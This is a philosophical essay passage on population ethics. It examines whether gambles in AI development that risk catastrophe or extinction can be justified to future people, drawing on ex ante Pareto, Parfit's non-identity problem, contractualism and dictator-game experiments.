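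In an example from Mahtani's *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* (2020), a doctor, Penelope, is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, who have the same acute illness. She has one dose of medicine. The receptionist tells her that Ms Smith has arrived and that Ms Jones will be late. Penelope knows that these are her two patients, but thinks Ms Smith is equally likely to be Alice or Belinda. She can give Ms Smith the whole dose, leaving Ms Smith with a well-being of 10 and Ms Jones with 0, or split it, leaving each with 4.

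| | If Alice is Ms Smith | If Belinda is Ms Smith | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dose: Alice | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Whole dose: Belinda | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Whole dose: Ms Smith | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Whole dose: Ms Jones | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split dose: either patient, by any name | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Penelope can think of her two patients as Alice and Belinda or as Ms Smith and Ms Jones. Giving the whole dose to the first arrival improves both women's prospects from 4 to 5 if she uses the first pair of names, but the same choice is much worse for Ms Jones if she uses the second.

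Such rival descriptions are easy to produce. If a coin has landed out of sight, we can introduce the name "Frank" to refer to Chris if it landed heads and to Dom if it landed tails. Mahtani sees no principled way to exclude artificial names like this. Frank is a real person, and we might later learn a great deal about him without finding out whether he is Chris. Choosing one set of descriptions as morally relevant would already be a moral decision, whereas ex ante Pareto was supposed to need only a concern for each person's prospects.

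She considers two ways to complete the principle. On the first, an option is better if it improves everyone's prospects under at least one set of descriptions. Almost any option with a higher expected total would then qualify. For a population of six, we can roll a die and use the result to define six descriptions, each equally likely to fit any of the six people. Everyone so described has exactly average prospects, so whatever raises the average is better for all of them, and the principle becomes a form of utilitarianism. Roberts's equal chances for possible people work in much the same way, and they also ended up ranking options by their totals.

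Mahtani prefers a far more demanding version, which requires an option to improve everyone's prospects under every set of descriptions. It can still favor a gamble in which all the people affected share the same fate, because renaming them doesn't change what any of them can expect. A gamble between shared success and shared extinction could therefore pass for people alive today, if everyone's life would be as good as everyone else's within each outcome. The requirement usually cannot favor a gamble that helps some people at the expense of others.

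Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, objects that this requirement is too strong. Suppose that half a dose would do Alice and Belinda almost no good, so we toss a coin for the whole dose. Both women would prefer this to splitting it, and it seems fair. But we can call whoever will win "Ms Lucky" and the other "Ms Unlucky". Ms Unlucky will get nothing from the toss but would have gained a little from half a dose, so the principle no longer supports the toss. Bovens thinks that merely introducing two names should not remove a good argument for a fair lottery. Mahtani (2024), in *Replies to commentators*, agrees that her version settles fewer cases than we might expect, but she considers the original principle incoherent, so she does not think we can return to it.

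In *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (2025), Gustafsson and Kacper Kowalczyk offer a different solution that they argue saves the principle. They support it by comparing it to a standard solution to a similar puzzle in quantified epistemic logic, the formal study of what people know about particular things. They also argue that even an unsolved puzzle would do limited damage to ethics and welfare economics.

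One approach in that branch of logic, associated with Jaakko Hintikka, makes some inferences depend on knowing who someone is. Penelope knows that the first arrival is Ms Smith, but it does not follow that there is a particular woman whom she knows to have arrived first. A similar rule for ex ante Pareto would count a person's prospects only under names whose bearers the decision-maker can identify. If Penelope knows Alice and Belinda well and knows only that Ms Smith is in the waiting room, the rule plausibly counts prospects under "Alice" and "Belinda" but not under "Ms Smith". It is less clear which names should count if she has talked to Ms Smith for an hour and knows Alice only from a few emails. Mahtani raised a worry of this kind in 2020, arguing that no name has a special status just because it seems more familiar.

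### From unknown people to undecided people

None of these solutions was designed for people whose existence depends on the choice. Mahtani assumes a fixed population in which each description fits exactly one person, and the decision-maker knows that it does. The name "Sofia" does not meet this condition, because it refers to no one who ever lives if we choose restraint. Descriptions by age, from "the oldest person alive in 2150" down to "the ten-billionth oldest", do better because each of the three groups has ten billion people, but after extinction they fit nobody.

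Even if extinction were impossible, our decision about AI could still change whom a description refers to. Penelope does not know which woman is Ms Smith, but her decision will not change who Ms Smith is, so she can ask how the same patient would fare with a whole dose or with half. The oldest person alive in 2150 would be one individual if we built AI and another if we did not, so asking how "she" would fare in each case compares two people. Requiring agreement under every description does not make them the same person, and a rule that we must know who someone is would exclude people who have not yet been conceived.

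A defender can still argue that we ought to make things better for whoever lives in 2150. This is close to Hare's proposal, and it is plausible in Clare's case. But it is a separate moral principle that needs its own defense, because it does not follow from the thought that made ex ante Pareto attractive, namely that each person's prospects matter.

### A description that fits nobody

Suppose we accept the principle. If anyone is alive in 2150, building AI at the original odds gives them an expected value of about 93.5, compared with 50 under restraint.

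Now suppose that the project is extremely dangerous, with a 10% chance of success, a 1% chance of a survivable catastrophe and an 89% chance of extinction. If anyone is alive in 2150, they can expect

(0.10 × 100 + 0.01 × 20) / 0.11 = 10.2 / 0.11,

or about 92.7. The score has fallen by less than one point because the calculation leaves out extinction. On Roberts's method, where *e* is again a possible person's tiny chance of existing, building is now worth only 10.2*e*, against 50*e* under restraint.

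| | Success | Survivable catastrophe | Extinction | People of 2150, if there are any | Roberts's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build, original odds | 90% | 8% | 2% | 93.5 | 91.6*e* |
| Build, extreme danger | 10% | 1% | 89% | 92.7 | 10.2*e* |
| Build later and more safely | 96% | 3% | 1% | 97.6 | 96.6*e* |
| Restraint | none | none | none | 50 | 50*e* |

If every possible survivable catastrophe were an extinction instead, the original score would rise from 93.5 to 100. So this description cannot by itself justify a gamble that could end in extinction. Anyone who uses it also needs a separate reason to avoid extinction.

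We could instead give the people of 2150 a score of zero if there are none. That would lower the extremely dangerous project's score to 10.2, which seems closer to the truth. But when a town has no mayor, nobody is worse off for missing the mayor's salary. Giving the empty role a score of zero amounts to saying that it is better for the role to be filled. That may well be right, but it is a claim about the value of people existing, not about the interests of the people of 2150.

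Contractualists have begun to consider standpoints that may turn out to have no occupant. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, describes a forced choice between firing a revolver with one round in its six chambers at a person and destroying a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. Each act has a one-in-six chance of killing one person, so many people would treat them as equally bad.

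Zameska argues that a contractualist should destroy the box. The person in front of the gun has a *definite* standpoint, because we are certain that someone is there. The standpoint of the person in the box is *indefinite*. If the box is empty, firing the gun endangers a real person to protect nobody, and that person could reasonably object. Zameska limits the argument to ex post contractualism and to choices where the possible harms are equal. For other choices, Zameska tentatively suggests discounting a complaint by the probability that anyone is there to make it. The complaint about death made by the person in the box would then count for a sixth, while the complaint of the person facing the gun would count in full.

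People alive today occupy definite standpoints. This gives some support to the claims of a dying patient who needs a cure from AI, but also to those of the billions of people an AI disaster could kill. The standpoint "survivor of an AI catastrophe" is indefinite. At the original odds, there is an 8% chance that anyone will occupy it if we build AI.

Carl, however, differs from the person in the box, because a decision about AI affects whether anyone will live in 2150 at all, whereas the box is already full or empty when you choose. If we discounted later people's complaints by the probability that they will exist, those complaints would keep 98% of their strength at the original odds and only 11% under extreme danger. A company could then weaken future generations' objections by making their extinction more likely. The discount may be sensible when we are unsure whether someone is there,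 but we cannot use it to decide whether we may ensure that no one will exist.

Kumar's treatment of empty standpoints is better in this respect. If a community adopts the Risky Policy and nobody ends up living in the further future, he thinks the policy was still wrong, although it wronged no one in that future. His standpoints don't include an interest in existing, so the policy was wrong because of the danger it posed to people who might have lived, not because they never lived.

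### The same terms for gains and losses

If we set extinction aside and describe future people as "the people of 2150", their lives are worth 50 more after a success and 30 less after a survivable catastrophe, compared with restraint. If we instead speak of Sofia, Carl and Rosa as individuals and refuse to compare existence with non-existence, no one born later gains from success or loses from catastrophe.

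It would be convenient for a defender of the gamble to switch between the two. When describing success, she could speak of everything AI will do for the people of 2150. When someone asks about catastrophe, she could answer that Carl has no complaint, since he would never have existed otherwise. She would then count the gains and ignore the losses, and almost any gamble would pass. Consider a project with a 1% chance of success, a 97% chance of a survivable catastrophe and a 2% chance of extinction. On her method, it offers later people an expected gain of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 and no loss, so she should approve of it. If she counts losses by the same description, the result is

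0.01 × 50 − 0.97 × 30 = −28.6.

Roberts found a similar fault in the defense of the lottery thief, which used hindsight to evaluate the theft but only foresight to evaluate the honest draw.

Critics of AI can make the opposite mistake. They might condemn a catastrophe for harming the people of 2150, whoever they turn out to be, but deny that success would benefit anyone because the particular people alive then would not have existed if AI development had been restrained. By this reasoning, benefits to later people could never justify a project that had any chance of making them worse off, including the building of railways.

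Someone who counts both gains and losses by description can still defend the gamble in the main example, where the expected gain is 0.9 × 50 − 0.08 × 30 = 42.6 before accounting for extinction. But in doing so she accepts that later people can have a complaint if the risk was too high or if there was a better alternative. The safer, later launch offers the people of 2150 an expected 97.6, compared with 93.5 for launching now. If she launches now and a catastrophe follows, she cannot tell the survivors that no option offered people in their position better prospects. She might still hope that Carl would waive his complaint because he is glad to be alive.

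## Whether those who owe their existence to the gamble can complain

Carl, who would exist only if a survivable catastrophe occurred, may well be glad to be alive. Parfit thought that people in this position would give up any claim to have been wronged. A defender of the gamble could therefore argue that even if it ended in catastrophe, nobody born later would have a grievance.

### Parfit on regret and waiver

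In one of Parfit's cases, a 14-year-old girl has a baby. Because she is so young, she gives her son a bad start in life, though his life is worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Someone might object that every child has a right to a good start and that she violated her son's right.

Parfit answered by citing a letter to *The Times*, which *Children's rights and the non-identity problem* (Magnusson 2019) describes. A British politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, and a man born to a 14-year-old mother wrote to object. His childhood had been hard, but he now enjoyed his life and rejected the idea that it would have been better if he had never existed. In a passage that Kumar quotes, Parfit imagines being a child whose mother knowingly conceived him with a condition that would shorten his life.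 If someone told him that she had given him a right nobody could fulfill, he writes, "I would waive this right."

Waiving a right normally makes an act permissible, as when a patient agrees to surgery. But the girl's son did not exist when she made her choice, so he could not have waived his rights beforehand. Parfit compared such cases to that of a surgeon who amputates an unconscious patient's arm to save her life. The surgeon cannot ask her, but he can be confident that she would agree, so he does not violate her rights.

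In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit proposed the Consent Principle, which says it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they could not rationally consent. If they cannot consent at the time, he suggested, we should try to treat them only in ways they will later endorse. Philosophers call this later approval, or lack of regret, *retroactive endorsement*. On Parfit's account, someone can have enough reason to consent to an act because it is good for them. Carl seems to have such a reason if his life is worth living.

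Parfit denied that the girl had wronged her son, but he did not conclude that she had done nothing wrong. He thought it would have been better if she had waited, and that her son could agree with this while being glad that she had not. So even if Carl waived every right he had, the builders of AI would still have to answer the charge that they could have brought about a better future.

### The passenger and the surgeon

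The philosopher James Woodward replied to Parfit in 1986 with the case of Smith, a black man whom an airline refuses to sell a ticket because of his race. The plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the airline still violated his right to equal treatment. Woodward concluded that a person's rights protect particular things and do not add up to a single interest in being as well off as possible.

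Parfit asked why saving the patient's life excuses the surgeon if saving Smith's life does not excuse the airline. Woodward answered that the surgeon never violated the patient's rights. Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, think this answer needs an explanation of how the two cases differ. They suggest that the surgeon acts for the patient's sake, reasonably assuming that she wants to go on living and pursuing her own goals, while the airline disregards Smith's claim on it. A surgeon who operated on unconscious patients only to practice his skills for profit might wrong them, even if they benefited.

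A defender of Parfit can point out that the airline had no idea the plane would crash. Given what anyone knew then, it treated Smith badly, and he benefited only by luck. The builders of AI, by contrast, can predict that people born long after a catastrophe will owe their existence to the project. Smith's case therefore does not show whether someone can complain about a choice that predictably benefited them.

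### Better off and still wronged

Hurley and Weinberg describe a case in which the benefit is both predictable and intended. A skilled plastic surgeon anesthetizes a woman in her sleep and operates on her without her consent to make her more attractive. She later agrees that she looks better and is better off overall, but he has still wronged her. Similarly, a friend who redecorates your living room while you are climbing in the Himalayas and can't be reached violates your rights, even if the result is to your taste and you would have said yes.

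They explain these cases by saying that people have claims on one another, such as not to be deceived or operated on without permission. These claims do not depend on what would make anyone's life go better. Retroactive endorsement, as Parfit understands it, shows only that the person is better off, not that nobody wronged her. The woman can be pleased with her new nose and still be right to resent the surgeon.

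Hurley and Weinberg also use Parfit's view against him. He accepts that the girl's son can be glad to be alive and still judge that she should have waited. If being glad does not cancel that judgment, why should it cancel the judgment that she wronged him? Parfit could reply that the son can give up his right but cannot change the fact that another choice would have been better. But being glad about an outcome is different from giving up a right. A landowner, for example, may like the path that a trespasser built across his land and still object to the trespass.

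The comparison with cosmetic surgery is imperfect because the woman already had a body and the authority to decide what happened to it, and would have kept both if the surgeon had left her alone. Carl would not have existed without the builders' gamble, so we need to say which of his claims they violated. Magnusson proposes that every child has a right to be born into conditions that can meet basic needs, such as health, shelter and adequate care. Parents who knowingly create a child in worse conditions create a claim that they know they cannot satisfy, like someone who promises to help paint a friend's house despite knowing that their own heart condition rules out physical work. On this view, Carl's complaint depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If his life is merely much poorer than Sofia's, he may have no complaint of this kind.

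Hurley and Weinberg find support in the law of negligence, which holds people responsible for injuries they carelessly cause even if the victim gained on balance. They argue that a polluter would remain liable to people who owed their existence to the pollution. But in the closest real cases, children sued over having been born with severe disabilities, and Magnusson notes that judges typically rejected their claims because they could not compare a disabled life with no life at all.

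### Approval that comes afterwards

The philosopher David Boonin has defended the idea of waiver by arguing that a child born into bad conditions would have consented beforehand if that had been possible and, separately, that the child will consent later. Magnusson rejects both arguments.

An unconscious patient already has an interest in staying alive, so a surgeon can infer whether she would consent. Before a child is conceived, nobody has an interest in being born. We can imagine a possible child choosing between a bad life and no life, but Magnusson compares that choice to a robber's offer of "your money or your life". Agreement under such pressure does not count for much. The comparison is inexact because a possible child, unlike a robbery victim, has no life to lose. But if a possible child loses nothing by never existing, it is hard to see why it would agree to accept any hardship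 in order to be born.

Consent given later has a different problem, since it can hardly be what makes an act right if later refusal would not make the act wrong. An emergency operation, like Dworkin's transfusion, can be permissible even if the patient later objects to it on religious grounds. A reasonable expectation of later approval does not seem to be enough either. If it were, a cult could justify brainwashing an unconscious man, since it could expect him to be grateful once he became a member.

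Magnusson thinks being alive also biases people's judgment, though less drastically. People adapt to bad circumstances and prefer what they are used to. They also tend to think of never having existed as a loss, although nobody would have been there to lose anything. Parents who neglect their duties can therefore count on forgiveness they did little to earn.

He also changes Parfit's amputation case so that the surgeon deliberately crashes into the patient's car in order to operate on her. Once she is trapped, amputation is the best option for her, but that does not excuse him for trapping her. Similarly, the builders of AI could not excuse a catastrophe by saying that a life in its aftermath was the best Carl could have had, because they would have created that situation. However, the patient had two healthy arms before the crash, while Carl never had anything better than the life he got.

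### Blame without full regret

Kumar accepts that the victims of the Risky Policy cannot wholly regret it, since they do not regret their own existence, but he argues that they can still blame the community. On his view, whether they regret the policy depends on what it has meant for their own lives, while whether they blame the community should depend on how it treated the interests of people in the further future, given what it could reasonably have known. The community endangered those people for a slightly higher standard of living, and its lack of concern has shaped the victims' lives. Kumar admits that such blame is less personal than usual, because the community had no attitude toward any of the victims as individuals.

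In 2016 Finneron-Burns argued that existence does not cancel a complaint, even if it is a benefit. Something can be good for a person without outweighing every burden that comes with it. She thinks that people whose lives are barely worth living could reasonably reject a principle that allowed others to create them, even though they would not otherwise exist.

In *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, Katz gives a defender of Parfit some good replies. He uses Boonin's example of Wilma, whose doctor tells her to take a pill every day for two months before conceiving. She finds this inconvenient and conceives at once, and her daughter, Pebbles, is born incurably blind. If Wilma had waited, she would have had a sighted son instead. Pebbles faces real hardships, but she has a loving mother, adores Mozart and is happy to be alive.

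Katz agrees with Kumar that Wilma violated a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, so contractualists can say that she acted wrongly. But to show that she wronged Pebbles, they must show that Wilma could not justify her choice to Pebbles herself. Pebbles's blindness gives her a reason to object, and everything she values in her life gives her a reason to accept her mother's choice. Katz thinks Pebbles could reasonably do either. He points out that Finneron-Burns accepts this too, but he thinks she underestimates what follows from it. If Pebbles can reasonably accept the choice, it is unclear that Wilma wronged her. Finding one good reason to object isn't enough, because a weightier reason can defeat it, as happens when an operation saves the life of a patient who never agreed to it.

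Weinberg tries to exclude the good things in Pebbles's life from this calculation. She imagines a life as a scale with good things on one side and bad things on the other. In her view, Wilma put blindness on the scale but cannot take credit for the scale's existence, because nobody can lack existence. Katz replies that it seems arbitrary to blame Wilma for the bad things on the scale without crediting her with the good ones, since neither would be there without the scale.

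The defender also gets some help from the philosopher Michael Otsuka, who argues that it matters morally whether someone is worse off than she could have been. If so, Carl has a weaker complaint than the people Parfit's lazy technician injured, because they would otherwise have been healthy.

None of this shows that Wilma was free to ignore her doctor. On one reading of contractualism, Katz says, she acted wrongly even if she did not wrong Pebbles. On another, acts are wrong only if they wrong someone in particular, and then she may have done nothing wrong. A defender of the gamble who relies on waiver needs the second reading. But that reading permits far too much, because it would allow the builders of AI to cause any catastrophe, provided that everyone alive at the time consented and everyone born later had a life barely worth living.

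### Waiver by a whole generation

In *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, Rendall (2011) describes a gamble much like the one on AI. A country builds nuclear weapons to deter an enemy, and eight generations live in peace. Then a war kills two thirds of the population, and every later generation struggles to survive in a polluted world. Rendall thinks the people alive when the war breaks out may have no complaint, because they too stood to gain from deterrence and were unlucky. Those born afterwards inherit only the damage. But they would not exist if the country had relied on its army instead, so perhaps they would all waive their rights.

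He argues that we should not let them. Suppose a city has ten apartments and 1,000 applicants. If applicants may waive their right to a habitable home, landlords can pick those who will put up with squalor. Each tenant is glad to have been chosen, and all ten may be different people from those who would have rented decent apartments. No tenant is then worse off, yet landlords get more than they deserve and tenants as a class get less. The law often deals with such problems by making a right inalienable, so that its holder cannot give it up. Minimum wages work this way, although they prevent some people from getting a job by accepting less.

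The rejected applicants are real people, whereas possible people who are never born lose nothing. Rendall answers this objection with the example of ticket scalpers. The fans who buy from them are delighted to get in, but without the scalpers, other fans would have had the tickets. Even if those other fans have no grievance, he thinks the scalpers take a benefit that belongs to buyers as a class, and he calls this kind of wrong impersonal. An impersonal wrong gives Carl a reason to condemn the builders of AI, but it does not show that they wronged him in particular.

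Rendall's account of exploitation comes closer to a personal complaint. A doctor who charges an extortionate price for a life-saving operation exploits the patient, even though she gains more from it than he does. In an example from Woodward, a boy's parents meet while working at a chemical plant, and the plant's pollution later gives the boy cancer. The company might say that he would have accepted the cancer in exchange for being born. Rendall answers that influencing who is born requires no sacrifice, and people do it all the time without asking for anything in return. If someone delays your mother for five minutes in a supermarket and she conceives you that evening, you owe that person nothing. AI developers aren't entitled to ask for anything in return either.

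A waiver by ten billion people would also be difficult in practice, because each person can waive only their own right. Some survivors would refuse, even if they were glad to be alive. Others might have lives so bad that they would rather not have been born, and Parfit's argument doesn't apply to them.

### Risks that parents impose

Despite doubts like Shiffrin's, most people think that parents may usually expose a child to the risks of life without her consent. To work out which risks parents may impose, Weinberg asks in *The Risk of a Lifetime* (2015) whether it would be irrational for them to accept the same risk as a condition of their own birth, in return for being allowed to have children on those terms. A small chance of asthma would pass this test, but a high chance of a painful disease that kills in childhood would not.

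The test assumes that the person will be born whatever happens. Without this assumption, existence could count as a prize, and it might seem rational to accept almost any risk to get it. Jeffrey Reiman, whom Rendall discusses, makes a similar assumption. He argues that people choosing principles before birth would care about being healthy, but not about being one particular individual. If a mother threatened to have a different child unless this one accepted a birth defect, her threat would be empty, because the child could be born as someone else.

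In the main example, leaving extinction aside, a person born after the AI project has about a 92% chance of a life like Sofia's and an 8% chance of a life like Carl's, while restraint would give everyone a life worth 50. Under Weinberg's test, it would not be irrational to accept those odds, but it would be irrational to accept a project with a 1% chance of success and a 97% chance of a survivable catastrophe. The survivors of both projects might be equally glad to be alive, so the test distinguishes two gambles that retroactive endorsement treats alike.

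Hurley and Weinberg argue that whether parents have been negligent also depends on whether they could easily have done better. They reject the standard that any life worth living is good enough. They also note that many people would find a duty to do one's best for future people too demanding, because it ignores the interests of people alive now. In the example, the safer, later launch would reduce the chance of being born into a catastrophe from about 8% to 3%. Builders who could easily have waited might therefore be negligent, even if a rational person could accept their gamble.

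Weinberg adds the condition that parents should have a child because they want to love and raise it. The philosopher David Wasserman, whom Hurley and Weinberg quote, similarly thinks that parents' reasons need not be selfless but should include the child's own good.

Hurley and Weinberg illustrate why motives matter with the example of a man who knows he has a serious disease and that he will stop being infectious if he abstains for a while. He doesn't want to wait, so he sleeps with a woman without telling her, and infects both her and the child they conceive. If he had waited, he would have fathered a different child. Hurley and Weinberg think he wrongs the woman and the child in the same way, by putting his pleasure ahead of their claims on him.

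Rendall uses an example of Parfit's in which two women, Paula and Petra, will each have a child with a disability if they conceive now. Paula could avoid this by waiting, but Petra's child would have the disability whenever she conceived. Rendall criticizes only Paula, because she puts her own convenience ahead of her child's health. Builders of AI who refuse to wait for a safer launch are in Paula's position, while survivors who have children in a damaged world because no better conditions are available are in Petra's. It would be strange if Carl could blame his parents for bringing him into that world but not the people who damaged it.

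Motives do not change the odds, since a greedy company and a generous one might offer later people exactly the same gamble. They matter less when we judge the gamble than when we judge how the builders treated the people exposed to it. Parents also have years to act on their intentions, while most AI developers will be dead when people born in the next century need help. Developers would have to show their concern for those people beforehand, for example by paying for supplies that would be useful only after a catastrophe.

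### What other people think

Most people have never heard of the non-identity problem. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota (2025), in *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?*, tested whether it affects their behavior by using the dictator game, in which a participant receives a dollar and decides how much of it to give to a stranger. They recruited 841 people in the United States through an online platform in August 2022, and 823 remained in the final sample. Each participant played three versions in random order, and the researchers paid out one of them:

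- In the standard version, there was one possible recipient.
- In the identity-affecting version, there were eleven, each linked to a different amount between nothing and a dollar. Someone who gave 10 cents gave it to one person, and someone who gave 80 cents gave it to another. The other ten never learned of the experiment.
- In the random version, there were also eleven possible recipients, but the researchers drew one by lot after the participant had chosen an amount.

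The last two versions differ only in whether the participant's choice determines who receives the money. On average, people gave about 28 cents. Compared with the standard version, they gave 1.4 cents less in the identity-affecting version and 1.1 cents less in the random version, and the difference between these two reductions was not statistically significant. About two thirds of participants gave the same amount every time, while 12% gave less in the identity-affecting version than in the random one. Equal splits were 2.5 percentage points rarer in the identity-affecting version, so there may have been a small effect.

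An earlier experiment by Kopec and Bruner (2022), with 177 people in each version, found a much larger effect. Participants gave 23% of the dollar in the standard game and 15.5% in the identity-affecting one, and most of those in the second group said that giving nothing did no harm. But Kopec and Bruner had no random version, so they could not rule out that people give less when there are many possible recipients, or when they cannot picture the one they are helping, whether or not their choice affects who it is. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota found no significant difference in the average amount given when they looked only at each participant's first decision, the closest match to the earlier design.

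They conclude that most people accept what Parfit called the No-Difference View, on which it does not matter morally whether a choice affects the same people or different ones. But the game is a distant model of the problem, because every possible recipient already existed, at most a dollar was at stake, and keeping the money did not violate anyone's rights. Most participants also said that we can harm future generations, even after reading a summary of the non-identity problem. However, the paper describes its question about using up natural resources in two opposite ways, as asking whether this causes harm and as asking whether it does not, so the answers to that question are hard to interpret. Those answers also did not correlate with how people played the game.

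Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota say that such findings cannot settle the philosophical question, but the findings can suggest which arguments will persuade the public. If voters feared for later generations and an AI company replied that different people would otherwise be born, it would probably convince few of them. The findings do not count against Parfit, who accepted the No-Difference View and still thought that the victims would waive their rights. To test that claim, researchers would have to ask people who owe their lives to a bad decision whether it wronged them. The man who wrote to *The Times* is one such person, but people who feel differently may be less likely to write to a newspaper.

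### Survivors of an AI catastrophe

Carl would be just as glad to be alive if the builders of AI had accepted an 80% chance of catastrophe instead of 8%. Either choice would produce people who were glad of it, Sofia if the builders went ahead and Rosa if they did not, so we cannot use their gladness to decide which choice was permissible.

Suppose the survivors find the builders' records. In one version, they learn that the builders had good evidence for their odds, looked for a safer way and found none, and set aside supplies in case they failed. In another, they learn that the builders knew waiting would cut the risk of catastrophe by more than half, but launched anyway to beat a competitor. The survivors have the same lives in both versions and the same reason to be glad to be alive, but they have good reason to resent the builders only in the second.

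A defender could still say, with Katz, that a survivor who read the second set of records might reasonably accept what the builders did, because everything he loves depends on it. That would be a good reason for him to make peace with the past, but it would not oblige a neighbor who read the same records and was angry to do the same. Nor could the builders have relied on it when they decided to launch.

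Survivors who were already alive at the launch would not need to settle any of this to have a complaint, because the catastrophe would have made their own lives worse in the ordinary sense. They might make up most of the population for the first few decades.
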